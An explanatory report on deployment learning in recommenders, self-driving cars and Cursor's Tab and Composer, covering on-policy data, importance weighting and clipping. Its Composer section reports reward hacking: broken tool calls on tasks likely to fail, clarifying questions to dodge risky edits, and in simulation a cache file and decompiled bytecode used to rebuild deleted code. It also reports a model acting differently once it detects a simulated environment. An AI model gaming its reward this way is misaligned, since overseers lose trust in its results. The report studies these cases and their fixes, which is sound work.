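# Learning from deployment in recommender systems, self-driving cars and language-model agents: what carries over and what does not

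## How systems learn from their own use, and the argument from precedent

Deployment learning means improving a system with data from its own real use. Operators of recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone, have done this for years by training the systems on what people watched, bought or skipped. Companies that build self-driving cars do something similar with recordings from the road. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reports that in October 2015 Elon Musk was already describing Tesla's Autopilot as a service that constantly learns from the data Tesla's cars collect.

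Language-model agents, the newest of the three, are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, for instance to edit files or browse the web. Many people now use agents at work, and those who argue about the effects of this use usually cite recommenders and self-driving cars as precedents. Some observers expect agents to improve through use as the older systems did, while others expect that improvement to slow down, as it also did in the older systems. Both groups are comparing systems that learn from use in rather different ways, so this section first describes what the three have in common.

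### One loop, three systems

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* offers a working definition that fits all of them: the system has to record its experience, get a lasting gain from it, and confirm that the gain did no damage elsewhere. In practice the operator goes round a loop:

1. Serve a model to real users.
2. Record what the model did and what happened next.
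3. Turn the records into a training signal, often a score for each action.
4. Update the system.
5. Check for regressions, meaning cases that the old version handled and the new one does not.
6. Redeploy, and start again.

A pass through the loop can take an hour or several months.

When a viewer on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with 400 million daily users, watches 35 seconds of a 40-second recipe and then flicks past the next clip, the app logs both events. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes one of Kuaishou's recommenders, ranks those 35 seconds against the time the same viewer spent on earlier videos of similar length. In each training batch, the top quarter of these rankings count as +1, a tap on "dislike" counts as −1, and everything else counts as 0. The skipped clip therefore does not affect training unless the viewer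 also taps "dislike". Two other Kuaishou systems, *TAGR* (2026) for live-stream advertising and *OneLoc* (2025) for local businesses, train on the stream of user logs and periodically copy the new parameters to the machines that serve recommendations. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, OneRec-V2 increased time spent in the app by 0.467% over the previous version, and by 0.741% in a lighter edition of the app. The new version also had a new architecture, so those figures do not isolate the effect of the feedback.

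When a driverless Waymo car brakes harder than it needs to before a right turn, the passenger may say nothing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate model, the Critic, that searches driving logs for such events. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the same event, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in a simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The new version goes on the road only after a safety review. Waymo also runs an inner training loop entirely in simulation, where the Critic helps to score the driving model. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Much of what the cars learn therefore comes from simulation, and a model that Waymo built for the purpose does most of the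 scoring.

NVIDIA provides a language-model agent to more than 30,000 employees as an internal assistant. Its router decides which specialist part of the system should handle each question. If an employee asks how to claim for a train ticket and the router chooses the wrong specialist, the employee can mark the useless answer as bad. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports that NVIDIA collected 495 negative samples of this general kind in three months, used them to find where the system was failing, and rolled out its fixes in stages. A small fine-tuned model took over the routing. It reached 96% accuracy at a tenth of the size of the model it replaced, and cut the delay by 70%. These results show gains in cost and speed, but not how much the answers improved.

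### Policies, rewards and dependent choices

Engineers describe all three systems in terms of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses YouTube's recommender as a textbook case. There, the situation is a numerical summary *s* of what the viewer has watched, and the action is one video from a catalogue of about a million. The policy gives each video a probability proportional to exp(*s·v/T*), where *v* is a list of numbers describing the video and *T* controls how widely the choices spread. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, such as Kuaishou's +1, −1 or 0. Training makes the actions that received +1 more probable.

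Rewards are most informative about the version of the model that produced them. On-policy data comes from the same version that is being updated, so each update makes the existing data out of date. Suppose an old version showed cooking clips 1% of the time and football the other 99%, while the new version would split them evenly. Engineers can reuse the old logs if they weight each record by the new version's probability divided by the old one's. But only about ten of 1,000 old records involve cooking, and each has a weight of 50, so half of the estimate rests on ten viewings. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that policy gradients, a common family of training methods, require on-policy samples, which is why Cursor, a maker of coding tools, releases a new version of its code-completion model every two hours or so. YouTube cannot avoid the problem by training its model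 without viewers, because it can learn how a person reacts to a video only by showing it to them.

To test how much this matters, Kuaishou's OneRec team trained two versions of the model on roughly the same number of samples. The first learned only from videos picked by the older recommendation pipeline. The second also learned from videos picked by OneRec, which was serving a quarter of all traffic at the time. Compared with the previous OneRec, the first version lost 0.9% of video views and 5.0% of comments in the main app, while the second gained 0.7% and 6.4%. Both versions increased time in the app, by 0.165% and 0.227% respectively. Both also increased watch time, but the second did so by less (0.65%, compared with 1.05% for the first). The OneRec data was only partly on-policy, since it included choices by other versions of OneRec. Still, the test is fairly direct evidence that a system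 can learn something from its own choices that it does not learn from another system's.

There is a further distinction, between a choice that stands alone and a choice that changes what comes next. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, the system picks an action, sees a reward and moves on to a situation that does not depend on the pick. In a sequential problem each action shapes the later situations, so the system has to care about a whole string of rewards. The usual objective is the expected value of

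r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Set γ to zero and only the immediate reward remains, which is how a one-step recommender works.

A recommender can choose each item for the immediate response or plan over a whole session. A fifth clip of the same kitten may be the most likely to get a click but also lead the viewer to leave. Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, trained a policy to plan over a whole session, using a simulator built from an existing model's predictions of how users react. In a live test on a video platform, users watched 15.81% more videos for over ten seconds than under the standard one-step approach. Even so, the one-step approach works well enough that many large platforms still use it. Driving and agent work can't be treated one step at a time. A coding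 agent that misreads a file at its third step may fail a test at its fortieth, and someone or something then has to work out which of the forty steps caused the failure, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

### Weights and notes

Updating the system, the fourth step of the loop, can mean changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, or leaving the weights alone and storing lessons as text that the model looks up later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that chatbots normally remember a user in the second way, by reading facts about the user from a separate database while their weights stay fixed after release. A major reason for keeping the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned earlier.

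In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an agent improves from its own notes while its weights stay fixed. The agent attempted 97 simulated bank-customer tasks four times each, and after every attempt it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". When its only feedback was pass or fail, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without a memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. With these corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

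The tasks behind these gains repeated, so an agent that had stored the right answer met the same problem again. The experiment therefore measures learning on recurring work much better than learning that carries over to new work. The feedback was also free of errors, and the three researchers work for the company that sells the memory system. However, each model also did better when it read the notes the other had written, a result that has no parallel in weight training.

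Sources disagree about how much agents can learn from written notes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each reading the notes of those before, and argues that no set of notes will let the next student play well on the first try. On this view, whole jobs require many skills that notes can't teach, so agents will need changes to their weights. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) counts adaptation by any means as learning, including adaptation to what is in the model's context. Gradient Flow expects notes and revised instructions to spread first, because people can easily inspect and reverse them.

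The recommender and driving loops described above both work by changing weights. Any lessons from their history therefore apply most directly to agents that also learn by changing weights, and only loosely to agents that learn by adding to a file of written rules.

### The argument from precedent

The hopeful form of the argument runs as follows.

1. Data from use made recommenders and self-driving cars better.
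2. People now use language-model agents widely, and that use leaves records of what the agents did and how it turned out.
3. Agents resemble recommenders and cars in whatever made such records valuable.
4. So use will make agents better.

The sceptical form starts from the same history.

1. Recommenders met diminishing returns to further data, and self-driving cars took decades.
2. Agents will learn from use through the same kind of loop.
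3. Agents resemble recommenders and cars in whatever held those systems back.
4. So agents will also meet diminishing returns, or take decades.

The hopeful conclusion appears in several forms. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a paper on choosing between models for each step of a task, describes a flywheel in which more tasks produce more records, and those records improve the models that handle later tasks. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece adds that once deployment becomes part of training, the best model attracts the most demanding use and pulls further ahead. Silver and Sutton go furthest, predicting that data from agents' own experience will eventually far exceed the human data that today's models learn from. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof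 is a precedent for learning from experience in general, but a weaker one for learning from customers, because customers do not check each step.

The first hopeful premise also has an attribution problem, because Waymo changed its models while its fleet was gathering miles. It replaced many small specialised models with a few large ones and added a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. Waymo maintains that nothing substitutes for fully driverless miles, and that may well be right, but the improvement in its cars does not by itself show how much came from use.

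Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is the best-known sceptic. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he recalled a flawless Waymo ride from around 2014 and a self-driving demonstration from 1986, and called the long stretch between demonstration and product a "march of nines". By this he meant that each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Waymo's history also fits this slow timetable. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that it began as a Google project in 2009.

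Karpathy's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is an impression from experience, and it does not quite describe a plateau. Equal amounts of work raise the success rate by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, so its curve looks flat even though each step cuts the failure rate tenfold. Whether progress has stalled depends on whether a user cares about the success rate or the failure rate, and for a task where one failure in a hundred is tolerable, the later nines hardly matter. Karpathy limits the analogy to work where failure has serious consequences, such as production software.

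Karpathy's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which agents now get from the underlying language model. He added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads faster than anything physical, but he was less sure that agents get those abilities from the model, because language models still have many gaps.

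The two conclusions are compatible. Use could make agents much better for a few years and then add little, or add a little at a steady rate for decades. What separates the two camps is their third premise, and that depends on five properties of the system and its work:

- what the system can try with real users, and what a mistake costs;
- how much feedback comes back, and how soon;
- whether the feedback reports success or only a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a click;
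- how similar one event is to the next, so that a lesson from one applies to others;
- whether the objective stays fixed while the system learns.

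## Code completion and a coding agent at Cursor: two loops compared

Cursor, which makes coding tools, has trained both its code completion and its coding agent on live use by the same general method. Code completion works much like a recommender, so comparing the two products shows what changes when a company carries the method from one kind of system to the other. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The research on both loops predates the name change.

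Cursor Tab is a code-completion model. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Composer is a language-model agent that takes a request, such as finding the cause of an error, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has an answer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it trains Composer.

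| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | show an edit, or show nothing | the next step in a task that may take dozens |
| Volume | over 400 million requests a day | billions of tokens (word fragments) per training cycle |
| User's reaction | immediate | usually within an hour |
| New version | every 1.5 to 2 hours | about every five hours |
| Model | small, for speed | large |

### Tab: when to show nothing

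A completion model can annoy a programmer by interrupting as well as by being wrong. Sometimes the code so far doesn't indicate what the programmer will do next, and even a perfect model should show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, handled this with a separate filter, a small statistical model that scored each moment on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it trained Tab with policy gradients.

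Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, so it is better than showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Cursor can set any other threshold *t* by giving a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor doesn't have to supply *p*, because the model presumably learns to estimate it internally; a model that could not would keep losing reward.

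Kuaishou's video recommender, by contrast, counts a skipped clip as zero. A video feed has to show something next, so a reward that favours showing nothing would not be useful there. Tab's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there, which makes Tab slightly less of a one-step system than the simplified formula implies.

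The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 in the same amount of work and still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This helps programmers concentrate, but most of the improvement comes from leaving out bad suggestions, so the figures are weak evidence that live use taught Tab to write better code.

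### Composer: a noisier signal

Cursor updates Composer in a similar loop, and each new version must pass a set of tests before release, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Users get the new versions through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model for them.

The five-hour cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy, but Jackson and colleagues still found the training signal noisy and need large batches to see progress. A Tab reward refers to one suggestion the programmer has just seen, while a Composer user may be reacting to the combined result of dozens of steps, and may be annoyed by something that has little to do with any of them.

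Cursor keeps the exact reward secret, but *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures it uses to judge agents in live tests. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.) The first, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after set intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies to judge whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

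The Composer team used measures like these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, it reported these changes:

- the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often;
- users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups;
- the delay fell by 10.3%.

The team published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to just under 82%. The team also did not report the number of edits, and an agent can raise its persistence rate by avoiding difficult ones. Changes outside the model can affect the same two measures. In November 2025 Cursor reported that a new search tool for its agent had improved code retention and reduced dissatisfied requests.

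### Two ways around the reward

For Tab, showing nothing is a deliberate safe option, worth zero. During live training Composer found two safe options that nobody had intended.

One involved broken tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist. Cursor at first discarded every example that contained one, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This probably happened because training kept making valid attempts at those tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the broken calls that training ignored became more likely. In Tab's terms, a broken call was worth zero, while a valid attempt at such a task was worth less. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

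The other concerned clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, and a question contains no code that could be bad, so Composer learned to ask when an edit looked risky. Tab loses reward by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, but a quirk in Composer's reward meant that asking was never the worse option. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing stabilised. They have not published the new formula. A flat penalty on questions would not have worked well, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

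Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes failures of this kind more likely but also harder to miss. Any part of the production system, from data collection to the reward calculation, may contain a gap that the model can exploit. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users want working code, so each exploit becomes, in the researchers' words, a "bug report".

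The two failures only partly support this argument. Users who met a broken tool call may well have been unhappy, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions could not correct the model. The problem with the clarifying questions showed up in a chart of editing rates. Developers also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the agent has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out how the deleted function had been declared. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both with automated monitoring. Real users supply extra evidence that something is wrong, but engineers still have to collect and examine it.

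### Rarer and clearer feedback

Most of Composer's tasks are still short, so feedback comes within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours at a time, with the user returning only occasionally. The Composer team predicts that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about the next version of the model, Composer 2, research lead Federico Cassano said Cursor was shortening the training cycle for now but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

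Judging the finished work shows more clearly whether the task succeeded, but gives less information about which step went wrong. Cursor acknowledges this problem in its account of Composer 2.5, whose sessions can each run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call among hundreds and then recovers, that call barely changes the final reward.

Cursor's remedy is to correct the individual step. If Composer calls a tool that does not exist, for example, the training system returns to that step and inserts a hint listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model, for that step only, to match those probabilities without the hint. The customer plays no part in this correction. If tasks keep getting longer, users may continue to judge the overall result while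 methods like this one provide more of the feedback on individual steps.

### How much training still happens in simulation

Live use supplies only a small part of Composer's training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages. Cursor first took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, each on its own virtual machine with the same kinds of tools that customers' agents use. The platform that runs these sessions can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in one cluster.

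On CursorBench, the original Kimi model scored 36.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The research team attributes the improvement over Kimi to the extra training on code and the reinforcement learning that followed.

Sequoia's interviewer asked why a company with so much user data needed the simulations at all. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran the model for Cursor during this training, gave much of the answer. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, and the trainer can compare the attempts. If a success is worth 1, a failure 0, and 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. Each failure weighs more because the model can usually do this task. A real customer's request produces only one attempt. If it fails, the trainer can't easily tell whether the attempt was poor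 or the task was very hard, which is another reason the live signal is noisy.

Cassano added that people won't use a bad model, and without users it gets no feedback. Composer therefore has to learn reasoning and tool use in simulation before customers use it. Live training also wastes computing power, since processors sit idle while Cursor waits for fresh data. A simulated update to Composer 2 took between five and fifteen minutes, so Cursor could run 20 to 60 of them in the five hours of one live cycle. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day play a much larger role.

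In return, live training involves real customers. Cursor can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to simulate. According to Cassano, the model also sometimes detects that a simulated environment is fake and then tries tricks that it does not use with customers.

Cursor's later models have not reduced the role of simulation. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and its announcement contains no new results from the live loop. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* contains none either. It introduced a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together and released in July 2026. That model's training material included trillions of tokens of recorded work by developers and agents. This is also deployment learning, but it uses stored records of past sessions and lacks the rapid exchange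 between a model's newest version and its users. For the next model, Grok 4.6, SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports a longer training run on an AI-generated dataset.

Some improvements from deployment don't come from training the model. Heule and Katz describe an automated agent that searches Cursor's logs every week for new or growing problems and files reports on them, while other agents start on the repairs. In one concentrated effort, Cursor cut unexpected tool-call errors by a factor of ten. A customer would find the agent more reliable, even though nobody had changed the model.

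### Comparing the two gains

Tab's 28% improvement is about twelve times as large as Composer's 2.28%, but these figures do not show that live training works better for a recommender-like product than for an agent.

Acceptance and persistence measure different things. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key when it appears, and may delete the code a minute later, whereas persistence requires the code to remain for some time. The room for improvement may also differ. A rate that starts at 30% can more than triple, but one that starts at 80% can rise by a quarter at most, and Cursor has not published the starting point for either product. Cursor also raised Tab's acceptance rate partly by showing fewer suggestions. It cannot do this to the same degree with Composer, because Composer's user has asked for something and expects a response.

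The starting models differed too. Composer had already been trained extensively in simulated sessions, which may have produced the easier gains before any customer used it. Cursor compared the new Tab with the previous one, and the published account does not separate the effect of live feedback from that of other changes between the two models.

All these figures come from the company that sells both products. Outside tests of Cursor's models measure the finished product. For example, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding-agent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That ranking reflects the combined effect of the Kimi base model, the simulated training and any live training.

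## What a system can try, and what a mistake costs

Cursor's Tab can show an edit or show nothing, while its Composer can run almost any command that a programmer could type. Engineers call the set of actions a system can choose from at one decision its action space. The size of that set affects how much the system can learn from old records, and the actions in it determine how badly a trial can go wrong.

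### Is a recommender narrow?

A recommender can have more options at a single step than a language model does. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that chose among many millions of videos, with new ones arriving all the time. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. People often describe recommenders as narrow systems and agents as general ones, and recommenders are narrow in the sense that they always pick something from a list.

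Showing a whole page of videos multiplies the options. There are about 5 × 10⁸² ways to choose 16 videos from a catalogue of one million, even ignoring their order, and no system could learn the value of each page separately. Chen and colleagues got around this with two assumptions: a viewer interacts with at most one video on the page, and the value of a video doesn't depend on its neighbours. The model then only has to score single videos. If it gives a video probability *p* and fills the page with *K* independent draws, the video appears with probability

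1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

With 16 draws, a video with a *p* of 20% already appears on 97% of pages, so raising *p* further would make little difference. Training based on this formula stops promoting that video and leaves room for others. In a live test, this training increased watch time by 0.85% over training that assumed the system showed one video at a time.

An agent has no comparable shortcut, because its choices depend heavily on one another. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has already backed it up, but may be a disaster if it hasn't. The sequences of choices are also long. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a conversation over several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as Go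 and StarCraft. Even 1,000 tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Of the three systems, a self-driving car has the simplest choice at any moment, because it only sets steering and speed, and physics rules out most abrupt changes. But it makes that choice many times a second, and each choice affects the car's position when it makes the next. Driving therefore involves long sequences of actions, as agent work does, but with less variety in the actions.

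The effects of a system's options matter as well as their number. A recommender can show only items already in its catalogue, and the operator can remove an unsuitable item before anyone sees it. What a recommender can do to the world is therefore narrow, even though it has a lot to learn about. An agent composes its own actions, and nobody can list them beforehand.

### Learning from an older version's choices

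A recommender has millions of options but has tried only a few on any one person. Most of its evidence comes from logs of what earlier models recommended, and those logs overrepresent the options those models ranked highly.

Chen and colleagues showed the distortion in a small simulation with ten items, where item 1 has a reward of 1, item 2 has a reward of 2, and so on up to 10. The old policy picks low-reward items more often, with item 1 picked ten times as often as item 10. A new policy trained on these logs without correction ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its old frequency. Item 10 has ten times the reward of item 1 but appeared a tenth as often, so the new policy chooses the best and worst items equally often, about 4.5% of the time each. It chooses items 5 and 6, which have middling rewards, most often.

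Importance weighting corrects this problem, as in the earlier example of cooking and football clips. Each record gets a weight *w*, which is the new version's probability of the action divided by the old version's. With these weights, the new policy in the simulation learns to choose item 10 every time. On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidate videos from outside the previous model's top ranks. Viewers watched 0.53% more videos, but their total watch time did not change significantly.

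To calculate a weight, the operator needs the old probability. YouTube's engineers could not simply log it, because several recommenders contributed to the data and the team did not control them all, so they trained a second model to estimate it. An agent's operator can store the probability with the text, because a language model computes one for every token it writes. Small errors remain. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) points out that developers typically generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities.

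### Why old logs lose value on long tasks

When a task has many steps, the exact weight for a whole trajectory is the product of the weights at every step:

*W* = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ

This product averages 1, but it varies more as the task gets longer. When the task is long enough, a few trajectories have very large weights and nearly all the others contribute almost nothing.

Suppose the old version chose evenly between two options at each step, and the new version chooses one 55% of the time and the other 45%. The two possible weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and their squares average 1.01. If the steps are independent, the squared weight of an *n*-step trajectory averages 1.01ⁿ. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance formula from which this follows.

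The effective sample size measures the damage. It is the number of fresh on-policy records that would be as informative as the weighted old ones:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula divided by the number of records. Without that division, the formula gives roughly the number of records divided by the average squared weight when the set of records is large.

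| Steps in the task | Average squared weight | A million old trajectories are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 990,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 48 |

A shift from 50% to 55% would be hard to notice at any one step, but over 1,000 steps it makes a million trajectories only as informative as about 48. *VESPO* (2026) likewise concludes that exponential growth in the variance makes the plain method impractical for language models.

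A recommender that treats each choice separately belongs in the first row of the table. YouTube's recommender planned for reward over the following hours, but Chen and colleagues used only the weight of the current choice and ignored those of later ones, accepting a small bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weights over a limited number of tracks for a music recommender. In the paper's offline estimates, this gave better results than a single weight.

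Real agents differ from the example in two ways. One is that training changes some steps much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and found almost no change in the next-token probabilities at 83% to 98% of positions. Sparse changes help, but even a few can greatly reduce the effective amount of data. If 980 of 1,000 steps didn't change but the squared weight at each of the other 20 averaged 1.5, the product of the squared weights would average about 3,300, and a million trajectories would be worth about 300.

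The other difference is that an operator can keep successive versions similar. If the average squared weight at each step is 1.0001 rather than 1.01, a million 1,000-step trajectories still have an effective sample size of about 900,000. This is why it makes sense for Cursor to redeploy every few hours. It also means that an agent company can't rely on a large archive of old sessions as a recommender company can, at least for this kind of training. It can still use the archive in ways that need no weights, such as training a model to imitate the sessions that went well.

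### Clipping, and how old the data can be

Engineers can also cap, or "clip", the weights. YouTube capped them at e³, or about 20. In the earlier example, ten cooking records with a weight of 50 each made up half of an estimate. Under YouTube's cap they would count 20 each, so ten unusual viewings would have less influence, but the estimate would understate the contribution of cooking by 60%. Clipping thus lowers the variance but adds bias. The lower cap worked better for YouTube. When Chen and colleagues raised it to e⁵, or about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that a model with looser limits can overfit to a few logged choices that happened to do well.

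Trainers of language models usually accept a larger bias. As Zhang and colleagues explain, GRPO, a popular training method, weights each token only by its own ratio, not by the ratios of the tokens before it. This keeps the variance low but ignores that the new version might rarely have reached that point in the text. GRPO then clips the ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token from a successful answer is 20% more likely than it was under the old version, the training objective no longer rewards raising its probability. Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios up to the current token and leaving out the later ones, which add noise without correcting anything.

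A more drastic option is to drop the weights altogether. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this removes the variance that large weights cause, but the resulting bias grows with the gap between the old and new versions.

Researchers disagree about how large that gap can safely be. When Piché and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, a conventional setup stayed stable with 32 updates per batch of data but diverged with 64. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16, even though 80% to 95% of tokens still counted as effectively on-policy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that training on older data collapsed early without clipping.

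Tian and colleagues reused each batch for about 1,000 updates. With the usual clipping, training levelled off at a lower accuracy. With much looser clipping, it improved quickly but later collapsed. They traced the collapse to failed answers containing a token that had become extremely unlikely under the new version of the model. The model would no longer write the text that followed that token, but training kept using it to adjust the model. When they discarded those answers, the method matched or beat standard training on four of five models and ran about 1.5 times as fast.

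This result suggests that old data can be more useful than the multiplied weights imply. But Tian and colleagues used mathematics problems that a program could mark, and their data came from earlier in the same training run. Last year's customer sessions were with a different model, and a program can't mark them, so the result is weak evidence of how well an agent could learn from them.

### How much pretraining narrows the choice

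Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences are gibberish that a pretrained model would almost never write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how much this narrows the choice, using a branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. A model that chooses evenly among three tokens has a branching factor of 3. In the paper's tests, mostly on Llama models, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

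Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28 on science and mathematics questions under common sampling settings. At that rate, 1,000 tokens have about 10¹⁰⁷ plausible sequences instead of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. That is still far too many to search, but it is much closer to YouTube's 10⁸² possible pages. Many of the plausible sequences also differ only in wording and would have the same effect.

The choices that matter may be even fewer. The Qwen team had an untrained model answer a hard mathematics exam and replaced some of its tokens with the trained version's choices. About 38 replacements per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, 29 replacements lowered the trained model's accuracy to the untrained model's original level. Even where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the untrained model's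 top three more than 80% of the time. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that trained and untrained models differed most in the first two tokens of an answer, and that a suitable opening brought an untrained model close to the trained one's accuracy.

So for this sort of problem the reply is largely right, and training has to settle a few dozen decisions, not thousands. This is less clear for agents, which constantly read files, error messages and replies that they didn't write. Yang and colleagues found that unexpected feedback from the environment widened the range of plausible next tokens again, though less in heavily trained models.

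Narrowing also makes new behaviour harder to find. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quote, with a reward only for the exact words. A model that already produced the quote 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 updates, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at 0.5% never learned it. A reward for partial progress could teach models behaviours they almost never produced at the start, but it has to be accurate as well as detailed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that exploration is efficient only if the pretrained model already covers near-optimal responses.

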